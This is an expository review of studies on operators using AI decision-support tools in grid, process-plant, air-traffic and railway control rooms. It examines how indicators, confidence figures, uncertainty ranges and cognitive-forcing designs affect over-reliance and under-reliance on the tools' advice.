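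He faced seven scenarios on a test grid, each once with ACAT and at least once without it. The tool gave advice as text, and he could test remedies in a separate simulator before carrying them out.

ACAT recommended load shedding, or cutting off customers, too often. Operators treat this as a last resort, and the engineer managed every scenario without it. The tool did not suggest switching lines or starting idle power plants, which are both common remedies. It also identified places by number. Operators know substations by name, so the engineer had to translate each recommendation before he could judge it.

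The participant took between two and seven and a half minutes longer with the tool in four of the seven scenarios. He was faster in the other three, but in one of those he remembered the solution. In five scenarios, his trust in ACAT averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, about one point lower than his trust in the operations manual.

This is a rare record of an expert refusing poor advice in a control room, but it is weak evidence that indicators help. The engineer could reject load shedding without looking at any numbers, because it went against normal practice. The advice also lacked figures he would have needed, such as reactive power output, which affects voltage.

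He may also have refused good advice. Wenskovitch and colleagues did not count how many recommendations were right, so the study gives no rate of over-reliance or under-reliance. In one scenario, he solved the problem with much smaller changes to the grid when he had ACAT (a penalty of 182, compared with 369 without it). The researchers conclude that the tool helped him even though he didn't trust it. But he had already solved that scenario without the tool, so practice may explain the improvement.

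His own confidence also misled him at least once. While ACAT was available, he found a remedy in the simulator that removed every violation, but he carried out a shorter version instead. He was sure it would be enough, but it left part of the grid outside its limits.

### Process plant: faster with suggestions

Operators of chemical plants often have to set a valve or pump to a particular value, and software can recommend that value. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested such recommendations in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. They report 47 participants, who were non-expert students, although the two groups of 23 and 25 add up to 48.

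Participants worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed. In the second, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply, and in the third, a failed temperature controller led to a flood of alarms. One group had the emergency procedures on screen, while the other had the same procedures plus a box with the probable cause, a shortened procedure and, where needed, a numerical set-point.

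A set-point such as "Set the cooling water to 60%" is an instruction and doesn't include the result that an indicator would describe, such as how hot the reactor will get. The experiment therefore tests numerical advice more than explanation by indicators.

| Measure | Group with AI suggestions, compared with procedures alone |
|---|---|
| Time to react, respond and recover | Shorter |
| Accuracy of control actions | Higher |
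| Alarms, and plant diagrams opened | Fewer |
| Reported task load | Lower |
| Situation awareness | Lower |
| Recovery of the plant, and consequences of failure | About the same |
| Overall performance score | Lower |

Abbas and colleagues compare group averages without testing whether the differences could be due to chance.

One group could be more accurate and still perform worse overall because the two scores measure different things. Accuracy is how closely a person's control actions match those in the operating manual, which do not change with the state of the plant. A person can therefore make the prescribed adjustment and still fail to stabilise the plant. In the third scenario, for example, adjusting the cooling water by hand did not solve the problem. The participant had to call a supervisor to have the fault fixed on site, and keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime.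 Abbas and colleagues note that people with AI suggestions struggled to recover the plant and follow the set-points precisely during the flood of alarms.

The overall performance score is doubtful. Abbas and colleagues define it by recovery time, so the group with suggestions, which recovered faster, should have scored higher. They report that it scored lower and attribute this to how correctly people stabilised the plant, but their discussion later credits the same group with better overall performance. Perhaps a higher number on their chart meant a worse result, but they don't clarify this. The suggestions seem to have sped up recovery without preventing more failures, since the more concrete outcomes, such as plant shutdowns and reactor overheating, were about equally common in both groups.

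### Process plant: did people understand less?

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In their results and discussion, Abbas and colleagues report that it was lower with AI suggestions, but in their abstract and conclusion they report an increase. A decrease would make sense, because people with the suggestion box opened fewer diagrams of the plant, and eye tracking showed that they looked at the box more than at the procedures. Abbas and colleagues see the fewer diagrams as a sign that the AI had made the problem simpler. The AI may have both simplified the problem and lowered situation awareness, since people who get an answer quickly have less reason to look at other information.

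However, part of the difference in awareness could come from the questions researchers asked and when they asked them. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that researchers interrupted participants during each scenario to ask, for instance, why an alarm had gone off. They asked participants with the AI additional questions about its suggestions, and sometimes asked them the first question as early as the second minute, while the others typically got theirs around the sixth.

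The experiment also never tested wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the suggested set-points as optimal and measured poor performance by distance from them. People who strayed further from the set-points took longer to recover the plant. If every suggestion is right, the best strategy is to follow it without thinking, and poor awareness does little harm. Poor awareness would matter much more if a faulty sensor produced a wrong set-point, because the operator would need to know the state of the plant to notice the error.

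The system has one safeguard against a bad number. A second model, built from expert knowledge, calculates a range for the setting. If the learning program's exact value falls outside that range, the operator sees only the range. This could catch a strange value, but not an error that both models share.

Even so, many people with access to the AI preferred to rely on the on-screen procedures. Amazu and colleagues observed the full experiment, which had 92 participants in four groups, mostly master's students in chemical engineering and a few staff of the Politecnico di Torino. Some people in the AI group turned to the AI only when they realised that they had no time to follow a procedure properly. Others tried to follow both, thought that the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. A few skipped crucial steps while following its suggestions and failed to solve the problem. The AI group's results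 therefore describe people who had access to the AI but used it to very different degrees.

### Air traffic: when do controllers want an explanation?

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) found that air traffic controllers did not want explanations most when they disagreed with the software. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, who had nearly eight years of experience on average. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI detects a conflict between two aircraft and proposes turning one and changing the other's altitude. For each of 11 goals, they said whether they would accept the advice and whether they would need an explanation.

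| Goal or situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 of 8 |
| Disagreeing with the AI | 4 of 8 |
| Agreeing with the AI | 1 of 8 |

Controllers also wanted to know the reasons when advice seemed unsafe or biased. But reports and supervisors, for which almost everyone wanted an explanation, came last when they ranked the goals by importance. Safety came first. (With only eight people, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant.)

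All eight controllers would accept the AI's advice when they agreed with it. If they behave this way at work, explanations will do little to protect against mistakes that the controller and the AI both make, because hardly anyone will read them. The online participants who predicted student dropouts also spent less time on suggestions that matched their own choice.

Controllers who disagree with a recommendation run the opposite risk of refusing good advice without finding out why the software gave it. One controller explained, "mostly if I reject [the advisory], I don't need explanation". Rejecting advice this way does save time and stop bad advice. Another controller, however, thought that an explanation could completely change their decision. Both were answering about an imaginary case, so their answers show how they expect to act, not how they would act on a real recommendation.

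Trials with prototypes have also found little benefit from explanations. Fennedy and colleagues summarise MAHALO, a European project in which controllers saw either a proposal alone, a diagram of the possible solutions, or the diagram with a table of what the software was doing and why. The amount of information had no main effect on the controllers' responses, which included acceptance, agreement and workload. How closely the advice matched their own way of solving conflicts did affect their responses.

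Another project, ARTIMATION, tested coloured bars showing how much each factor raised or lowered a model's predicted take-off delay. Controllers preferred one of the three versions but criticised all of them because the chosen factors had little to do with their work. A bar can be easy to read and still not help a controller who sees no operational meaning in the factor behind it. Fennedy and colleagues don't mention any tests of deliberately wrong advice in either project.

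### Air traffic: finding fault with AI agents

Controllers can diagnose an AI's mistakes when the display shows things they would look at anyway. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers comment aloud as they watched two AI agents direct traffic in a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules and decides one instruction at a time, while Falcon optimises the plans of several aircraft together.

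When the controllers looked at an aircraft, the screen circled the other aircraft that limited what the agent could safely do with it. For Falcon, it also drew the planned routes. A list in the corner showed the instructions the agents had given.

In one case Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers pointed out that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. In another, Hawk kept giving an aircraft headings when a competent controller would have let it return to its own route. The controllers saw this at once but could not work out why Hawk did it. Falcon's complete plans gave them more information but took more effort to interpret.

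The circles helped because controllers already think about which aircraft get in each other's way. They can check whether a circle marks the right aircraft by looking at that aircraft's speed and position. The display did not score plans on delay or fuel, so the sessions didn't test performance indicators directly, but they support the idea that an explanation should be easy to compare with something the operator can see.

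These findings are preliminary, and the conditions favoured the controllers, who had no traffic of their own to direct and did not have to accept or refuse anything before a deadline. The controllers judged the agents by their own professional standards, and the study did not separately measure whether the agents had done worse than a person would. Procter and colleagues quote the mistakes that controllers noticed but do not count the ones that controllers missed.

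Controllers' trust depended more on how an agent performed than on how transparent it was. One controller described growing more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Controllers would distrust even a safe, easily understood agent if it did not work the way a good controller would.

### Railways: advice without the numbers

German train dispatchers receive recommendations during live traffic, apparently without the indicators behind them. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a pilot in six parts of the German network, each with 500 to 2,200 train journeys a day. The software spends up to 60 seconds searching for the plan with the least total delay at customer stops, taking train priorities into account. It uses a plan only if it can prove that the result is within 10% of the best possible.

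The dispatcher sees which trains to reorder or reroute, where, and how much time is left to do it. Zieger and Richta do not mention a figure for the delay a recommendation would save, although the software must calculate delay to choose a plan. A dispatcher deciding whether a change is worth making has to estimate the saving from experience.

Acting on a recommendation also takes several steps. The dispatcher reads it in a separate window, finds the trains in the main control system, decides whether the idea is reasonable, and then phones the signal setter, who operates the signals and switches. As a result, dispatchers do not carry out some recommendations, especially when many conflicts occur at once, which is the situation the railway company built the tool for.

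*Between compliance and complexity* similarly found that ambulance dispatchers used an automatic assignment system less often when an emergency was more complex. This may have been sensible if the system's choices were worse in complex cases, or it may have been under-reliance.

In the laboratory, time pressure tended to have the opposite effect. Novices rerouting flights reported using suggestions more when they were busy, and some students in the formaldehyde plant turned to the AI only when time was short. The difference may come from how much effort it takes to use the advice. Accepting the recommended route was the quickest option in the flight simulation, whereas a recommendation takes German dispatchers extra time and they can decide faster from experience.

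DB InfraGO plans to build the recommendations into its main control system and show the effects of each change there. The dispatcher would accept a recommendation with a click, and the signal setter would then accept or reject it. This should reduce under-reliance, but it also makes bad recommendations easier to accept. Catching them will depend on how clearly the screen shows the effects and on whether the signal setter checks each recommendation or assumes that the dispatcher has done so. Zieger and Richta, who work for the company, report positive and critical feedback from users but no controlled test.

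### Who took part, and was the advice ever wrong?

Many studies of control-room software do not test it with the people who would use it. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) analysed 25 studies on situation awareness, trust or explainability published since 2015. Only 11 took a user-centred approach to evaluation, and only two concerned railways. Some railway research has a different purpose. For example, *Explainable real-time predictive analytics on employee workload in digital railway control rooms* (Sobrie, Verschelde and Roets, 2024) predicts and explains the workload of Belgian control-room staff so that managers can prevent overload.

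None of the studies in the table counted how often operators accepted right and wrong recommendations that came with predicted outcomes.

| Study | Participants | What the numbers showed | Was advice ever wrong? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viebahn and colleagues (GridOptions) | 8 senior grid operators | Predicted line loading and amount of switching | No | Task success and trust (all 8); usability, workload and steps taken (3) |
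| Wenskovitch and colleagues (ACAT) | 1 power systems engineer | Grid conditions, in a separate simulator | Often poor, but not counted | Time, changes to the grid, remaining violations, trust, workload |
| Abbas and colleagues (formaldehyde plant) | 47 students | Recommended control settings | No, treated as optimal | Speed, accuracy, plant recovery, awareness, workload |
| Fennedy and colleagues (interviews) | 8 licensed air traffic controllers | Nothing, as the advice was imaginary | Only in imagined cases | Stated acceptance and need for explanations |
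| Procter and colleagues (Hawk and Falcon) | Air traffic controllers, number not reported | No scores; relevant aircraft, plans and instructions | Yes, in the controllers' judgement | Spoken comments |
| Zieger and Richta (ADA-PMB) | Train dispatchers in six pilot areas | Time left to act | Not reported | User feedback, without a controlled test |

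## Does showing the system's reliability calibrate reliance?

An interface can show numbers about its advice as well as about the grid or the trains. If operators knew how often the software was right, they might follow its advice when it deserved trust and check it when it did not. Most tests of this idea included wrong advice. Nearly all used students or online participants, except for a study of ten construction professionals and an older one of pilots.

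### What the number refers to

Suppose the software recommends strategy A, with a predicted peak loading of 92%. The screen could add any of these:

- overall reliability, such as "this tool's recommendations are right 80% of the time"
- confidence in one case, such as "90% sure that A is the best option for tomorrow"
- an uncertainty range on an indicator, such as "peak loading 92%, probably between 88% and 96%"

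Overall reliability is the same every evening, so it can help an operator decide how much to rely on the tool in general, but not which recommendations to refuse. Because confidence varies from case to case, it could help the operator tell good recommendations from bad ones. A range describes the grid, so the operator can compare it with the line's limit.

The first two can also be ambiguous. For example, a label reading "90% confident" could mean that strategy A will probably keep the line within its limit, or that no other strategy is likely to be better.

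### Calibrated and overconfident systems

A confidence display is *calibrated* if the stated figures match how often the advice turns out to be right. Of the cases marked 80%, about 80% should be right, and of those marked 60%, about 60%. An overconfident system is right less often than its figures imply. Here is an invented record of 100 recommendations from such a system:

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right, if calibrated | Actually right |
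|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 48 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 24 |

An operator short of time might sensibly check only the recommendations marked 60%. With this system, the operator would miss twelve errors among the others, compared with three if the system were calibrated.

Operators can't easily tell when a system's stated confidence is too high. If recommendations marked 80% are right only 70% of the time, an operator can expect 14 successes in 20 cases instead of 16, a gap that luck alone often produces. Luck is a much less likely explanation for 70 successes instead of 80 in 100 cases, but an operator who gets one such recommendation an evening needs over three months to see that many.

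Calibration is also not enough for operators to know which recommendations to trust. A tool that is right 80% of the time and marks every recommendation "80%" is perfectly calibrated, but the figure is the same for good and bad recommendations. And if the software calculates its confidence from the same wind forecast it uses for the recommendation, the confidence may stay high when the forecast is wrong.

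### Following an 80% reliable aid 80% of the time

People who know how reliable an aid is may still use that information badly. In *probability matching*, they choose each answer about as often as it tends to be right. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* gives the example of a light that is green 70% of the time and blue otherwise. People predict green on about 70% of trials, although they would be right more often if they always predicted green. Wiegmann reported this pattern in 2002 among people using automated aids. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, cite that work for tasks in which people see only the aid's answer, not the raw data.

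By the earlier formula for accuracy in a yes-or-no task, a person who follows an 80% reliable aid on a random 80% of trials will be right this often:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

Always following the aid would give 80% accuracy. If the aid is right with probability *p*, matching (following it only as often as it is right) lowers accuracy by (1 − *p*) × (2*p* − 1), which is 12 percentage points here. The loss is largest for an aid that is right 75% of the time, and falls to 4.5 points for one that is right 95% of the time.

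A person who is probability matching follows 80% of the advice from a tool that is 80% reliable. They follow right and wrong advice at the same rate, so their discrimination is zero, but their reliance can easily be mistaken for well-calibrated reliance because that rate equals the tool's reliability.

Group averages can also suggest matching when few individuals do it. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 students steered with a joystick while an aid warned of threats in photos from a simulated drone. They could switch screens to check the photos, but this took time away from steering. The aid was right on 80 of 100 trials, and 70% of its alarms were real, but nobody told the students this. The share of alarms they acted on without checking rose gradually toward 70%, from 29% in the first quarter of the experiment to 54% in the last. By then, however, 31 of the 41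 students were acting without checking on either more than 90% of alarms or fewer than 10%, so the average described few of them. A company that looks only at how often its control room accepts recommendations overall could miss the same split between operators.

People also seem to adjust too little to differences in reliability. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, found that people using a diagnostic aid fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest, conditions in which they should have relied on it more. Conversely, Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that people may keep relying on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it. One reason may be that people treat the aid as a teammate.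 *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* suggests that they follow some of the advice but also try to contribute, which usually gives the advice too much or too little weight.

### When departing from the aid pays

An operator's own judgment does help if they have independent evidence about the case. Suppose a tool chooses between two options and is right on 80 of 100 recommendations, and a live reading contradicts 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The reading then contradicts 18 wrong recommendations and 8 right ones. An operator who rejects these 26 and follows the rest will be right 90 times out of 100.

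A weaker clue may not be worth acting on. If the reading contradicts 60% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the right ones, that makes 12 wrong and 16 right, and refusing them all would do more harm than good. The rule is to refuse when

(how often the clue appears with wrong advice) / (how often it appears with right advice) > (chance that the advice is right) / (chance that it is wrong)

At 80% reliability, the threshold on the right-hand side is 4, so the strong clue, with a ratio of 9, justifies a refusal, but the weak clue, with a ratio of 3, does not. This assumes that following a bad plan and refusing a good one are equally harmful. If following a bad plan does five times as much harm, the threshold drops to 0.8, and even the weak clue justifies a refusal.

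This is the best argument for showing confidence case by case. The threshold is only 1.5 at 60% confidence, so the weak clue is enough, but it rises to 19 at 95% confidence, where even the strong clue is not enough. An operator who knows only that the tool is right 80% of the time would have to treat both cases alike.

The operator's evidence can be worth having even if the operator is less accurate than the tool. Bartlett and McCarley describe an ideal in which the person and the aid each judge how strong the evidence is, and the better judge gets more weight. If their errors are independent, then

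combined sensitivity = √(person's sensitivity² + aid's sensitivity²)

In a two-choice task with no bias towards either answer, an aid that is right 80% of the time has a sensitivity of about 1.68, and a person who is right 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 1.05. Together they could reach 1.98, which means being right 84% of the time.

People fell well short of this ideal. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, participants judged whether an image contained more orange or more blue dots, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Some saw only the aid's answer, while others also saw a number showing how strong its evidence was. The two groups performed about equally well. The number could have helped participants weigh the aid's answer against their own, but they apparently made little use of it.

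### Better calibrated trust, same decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), an influential early test of confidence displays for AI advice, found a similar gap between the potential and actual effects of showing confidence. In the experiment, 72 online workers predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 people, first alone and then with the option to switch to the AI's answer. Half of the workers saw a message such as "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated, and picked equal numbers of cases from each level of confidence.

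Workers who saw the AI's confidence figure switched to the AI clearly more often when that figure was above 80%. Without the figure, workers switched about equally often at every confidence level. The pattern held even for workers who had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's answer. So workers understood the figure and acted on it sensibly.

Their final answers were no more accurate, however. At high confidence, the workers and the AI seldom disagreed, so there were few chances to gain by switching. At low confidence, the case was usually hard for the workers too. They were right 65% of the time on average and the AI 75%, and the AI was ahead at every level of confidence. Ignoring the AI when it was unsure therefore gained them nothing. (Each combination of conditions also had only nine workers, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.)

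In a control room, the benefit would depend on whether operators can judge the situation better than the software when its confidence is low. If confidence is low because the wind forecast is uncertain, an operator with weather radar and live readings may do better, but if it is low because the grid is in a state nobody has seen before, the operator may have no advantage.

### Telling people where the AI is weak

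People and AI were more evenly matched in a similar task that Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, gave to 272 online participants. They judged whether Californians earned more than $80,000, and the AI was right on 32 of 40 cases. One group worked alone, and the other four saw the AI's answer in different forms:

| Shown to participants | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
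| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Answer, and the AI's confidence in the case | 82.5% |
| Answer, and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. They also did slightly better than the AI, unlike the groups shown the bare answer or the overall figure. The gains are small, and the researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so differences between participants could explain part of the gain over that group.

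The accuracy on similar people came from a second model, a decision tree that the researchers trained to predict the AI's mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups by features such as age and working hours, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right for the person's group. The screen did not explain the grouping, so participants could see that the AI was weak on a case but not why. The tree also correctly predicted whether the AI had made a mistake only 66% of the time.

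Behzad and colleagues had chosen the AI's eight errors with care. On half of them the displayed figure was below 80%, a fair warning. On the other half it was above 80%, so the AI was overconfident. This shows what each display did to the odds that a participant would follow the advice, compared with people who saw the answer alone:

| Type of advice | Told "80%" | Confidence in the case | Accuracy on similar people |
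|---|---|---|---|
| Right | × 1.3 | × 2.1 | × 2.2 |
| Wrong, with a low figure | × 1.4 (not significant) | × 0.6 | × 0.6 |
| Wrong, with a high figure | × 1.3 (not significant) | × 2.8 | × 1.9 |

(Odds are the number of cases followed for each one refused. If people follow 70% of some advice, multiplying the odds by 2.8 raises the share to about 87%, and multiplying by 0.6 lowers it to about 58%.)

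The overall figure seems to have made people slightly more willing to accept any advice. The case-by-case figures led them to follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice that came with a warning, but also considerably more of the wrong advice that looked certain. Across all eight errors, the decrease and the increase roughly cancelled out. Because people relied on the case-by-case figures, their success in rejecting wrong advice depended on how well those figures flagged it.

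Behzad and colleagues think accuracy on similar cases calibrated trust slightly better than confidence did, but the difference was not significant. This measure may still suit control rooms, because a grid company could calculate it from its own records, for example "right on 62 of 100 evenings with this much wind". An operator might also learn where the system is reliable, as the novices in the flight-routing experiment did when their training covered this for each algorithm.

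Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, summarise earlier work in which confidence figures or explanations sometimes improved calibration, sometimes increased over-reliance and sometimes had no effect on trust. Differences in how well the confidence figures flagged errors, and in how much information people had that the AI lacked, could explain much of this variation.

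### Reliability scores on a project dashboard

In *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*, Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues (2022) gave ten construction professionals a dashboard for a fictitious renovation of a seven-storey building. It showed the costs so far and three simulated outcomes (optimistic, moderate and pessimistic). One version also showed a reliability score for every KPI, a summary score for each outcome, and an explanation on request. The reliability score reflected who or what had supplied the data, how recent it was, and whether a contractual penalty applied.

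Each participant estimated the project's costs six times, using data of high, mixed and low reliability, with and without the scores. Eight of the ten were willing to give an estimate with the scores, but only four without them. Four participants used the scores to choose between the outcomes. Average confidence in the estimates, on a five-point scale, was 2.4 with the scores and 1.6 without, which was just short of a significant difference (p = 0.068). Participants also found the dashboard more useful with the scores.

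Fröhlich and colleagues measured people's willingness to estimate costs and their confidence, but not the accuracy of their estimates. Several participants complained that the dashboard lacked information about progress on the building site, and the scores did not provide it. The greater willingness to estimate might therefore reflect better use of the data, or the scores might have made inadequate data seem adequate.

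Scoring scenarios this way can also mislead operators, because a high score does not make a scenario more likely. Fresh data from a trusted source can support a pessimistic simulation as well as an optimistic one.

Participants rated the explanations behind the scores (4.7 out of 5) above the single summary score (3.7). One objected that a single value would have to be "the world formula" to cover more than 50 contract criteria. The explanations also let participants disagree with a score. One pointed out that the construction supervisor is sometimes a trainee, so a job title is a poor guide to whether a figure is right.

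### Figures, words and colours

The most relevant test on people who run technical systems is McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 experiment with pilots facing in-flight icing. Fröhlich and colleagues report that pilots made more accurate decisions when the system continually updated its confidence figure than when it gave one overall reliability value. This agrees with the income experiment and suggests that professionals can use a changing confidence figure under realistic conditions.

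Other formats have weaker support. Zhang and colleagues used the wording "8 times out of 10" because people tend to understand frequencies better than probabilities, but they did not compare the two. According to Fröhlich and colleagues, labels such as "low uncertainty" avoid arithmetic but can mislead. For example, an operator may take "low" to mean two points of line loading when the designer meant ten. Whether the label is worded positively or negatively also matters.

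In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss showed 41 students a radar image for one second, then a message that the aid was 75%, 50% or 25% confident that the image contained a target, along with a red, orange or yellow bar. The percentages were accurate, because a target was present in exactly those shares of the images. With clear images, students reported a target on 77%, 52% and 34% of trials, which closely resembles probability matching, although they had also seen the image themselves.

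When there was no target, students wrongly reported one 63% of the time if the aid showed 75% confidence, compared with 36% when they had no aid. Spain and Bliss regard this as a drawback of showing confidence. I think they are partly right, but someone making the best use of the figure would also report more targets at 75%, accepting some extra false alarms in return for fewer misses. With poor images, students also complied more with the aid when it showed high confidence if the researchers had described it as an advanced expert system. The experiment can't separate the effects of the number and the colour, and red may have been a poor choice because it usually means danger rather than certainty.

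Bartlett and McCarley list several experiments in which signals with a few levels, such as alarms with four degrees of urgency, helped people more than a yes-or-no signal did. Two other experiments found no such benefit.

| Format | What tests found | Tested on operators? |
|---|---|---|
| One overall figure | Slightly more advice followed, right or wrong | Pilots, who did better with updated confidence |
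| Confidence in each case | Better discrimination if the figure flags the errors | Pilots |
| Words | Can mislead | Not in these studies |
| Colours or graded levels | Mixed | Not in these studies |
| Reliability score for each KPI | More willingness to estimate, accuracy not measured | Construction professionals, not in real time |

### Would a range change which option looks best?

An error in the wind forecast could easily change which strategy is better. In the earlier wind example, strategy B's predicted loading is 88% and rises by one percentage point for every 20 MW of wind above the forecast. Strategy A's is 92% and rises by one point for every 60 MW. B therefore has the lower loading if the forecast is correct, but the higher loading if the wind exceeds the forecast by more than 120 MW.

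Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 MW, and the table shows the range that should contain the actual loading 80% of the time:

| Strategy | Predicted loading | 80% range | Chance of exceeding 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 88% to 96% | 1% |
| B | 88% | 75% to 101% | 12% |

An operator who sees only the predicted loading will probably prefer B on security. With either of the other columns, A looks safer, which gives the operator a reason to question the same recommendation.

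*Effects of patients’ hospital discharge preferences on uptake of clinical decision support* describes a tool whose advice depends on the range. It predicts a patient's risk of having to return to hospital, with an 80% interval, and recommends discharge only when the whole interval is below a target. If the target is 10% and the predicted risk is 8%, a rule based on the single figure would recommend discharge. But if the interval reaches 12%, the tool leaves the decision to the physician. A grid tool could use the same rule, and would then not recommend B, because B's range crosses the line's limit. The hospital experiment compared people who had the tool with people who did not, so it can't show what the range contributed.

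Ranges can also hide a real difference between plans. If one plan's loading ranges from 84% to 94% and another's from 87% to 97%, an operator may judge the plans equal because the ranges overlap so much. But if both loadings rise and fall with the same wind, the second plan could be three points worse in every forecast. To compare the plans, the operator needs their loadings under the same wind conditions, or the range of the difference between them.

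Nobody seems to have tested whether operators choose better when each indicator is shown with a range. The uncrewed-vehicle experiments included notes on uncertain conditions, but presented them with other information, so their separate effect is unclear. A direct test could give operators the table above with and without its last two columns, recommend B, and include evenings when the wind stays close to the forecast. Those evenings would help show whether the ranges improve operators' choices or only make them more cautious, so that they choose A every time.

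## Which other interface designs reduce over-reliance?

Some designs change the timing of advice, or withhold it altogether, to make people think about the decision itself and not only about whether to accept the software's answer. Most tests used online participants, but one used professional pilots and another included doctors. In every test, the software was sometimes wrong.

### Deciding first, waiting or asking

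*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting a quick judgement so that a person has to think it through. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the examples of checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that doctors must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of cognitive forcing on 199 online participants. People saw a photo of a meal and had to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI suggested swaps and scored each on two indicators, carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. Participants could detect this mistake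 from the photo but not from the scores.

Some people saw the suggestions at once. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, or had to wait 30 seconds, or had to click a button to see the AI's suggestions. These three forcing designs did about equally well, so the table combines them:

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestions at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
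| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice followed | none given | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by 16 points, although people still did far worse on the meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have made people do worse on the other meals. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that people followed 67% of the right advice with forcing and 72% without. The gap between the shares of right and wrong advice they followed would then have grown from about 8 points to 19, meaning that forcing helped them tell right advice from wrong. But people also had to choose the replacement, and for the complete swap over-reliance did not fall significantly (30% to 26%).

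The benefit was clearest among people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. They followed 57% of the wrong advice with forcing and 77% without it. Among the others the figures were 37% and 50%, which was not a significant difference. The people who benefited most also trusted the forcing designs less and were less keen to use them. Across all participants, however, the differences in trust (3.7 against 3.9 out of 5) and in willingness to use the system (3.6 against 3.8) were small and not significant, despite cognitive forcing's reputation for being unpopular. Control-room engineers probably enjoy hard problems more than most people, so forcing might help them but also annoy them.

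A milder version shows only part of the explanation and leaves people to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network with numbers on its links, and with 210 others correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. An indicator table could similarly hide one cell until the operator has estimated it, but nobody seems to have tried this.

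Having grid operators decide before they see the AI's recommendation suits a control room best, because they already work out many remedies by hand. But it may also make them reject more good advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray before seeing the AI's opinion relied on it less, even though the AI was more accurate.

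A 30-second wait does no harm the evening before, but with only a few minutes left it uses up time the operator needs to check the advice. The operator may also spend the wait on the phone. Giving advice only on request is probably the least effective design under time pressure. Some students in the simulated formaldehyde plant turned to the AI only after they had run out of time, when they were least able to check it.

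### Evidence in place of a verdict

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation. The software still gives reasons for one answer and offers little help with any other. Miller compares this to a friend who always announces an opinion and then defends it. A more useful friend would ask what you plan to do and give you reasons for and against it.

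Miller calls this second kind of software *evaluative AI*. It narrows the options to a manageable number without recommending one, gives evidence for and against any option the person asks about, and explains the trade-offs between any two. In Miller's example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. If the doctor opens one, the screen shows that the lesion's location and colour support that diagnosis, while the asymmetry and itchiness count against it.

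The argument rests on the way experts tend to decide, which is to form a hunch quickly and then test it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who stayed open to every possibility did not do much better. The trainees who did best settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. A grid operator who leans towards strategy B could likewise ask for evidence against it, and learn that it needs five switching actions and that its loading rises steeply in stronger wind.

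Miller intends this design for fairly important, infrequent decisions where the person is accountable and has time to explore. Planning for the next day fits that description well, but an operator with ten minutes before a line disconnects has little time to explore. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the design will probably require more effort.

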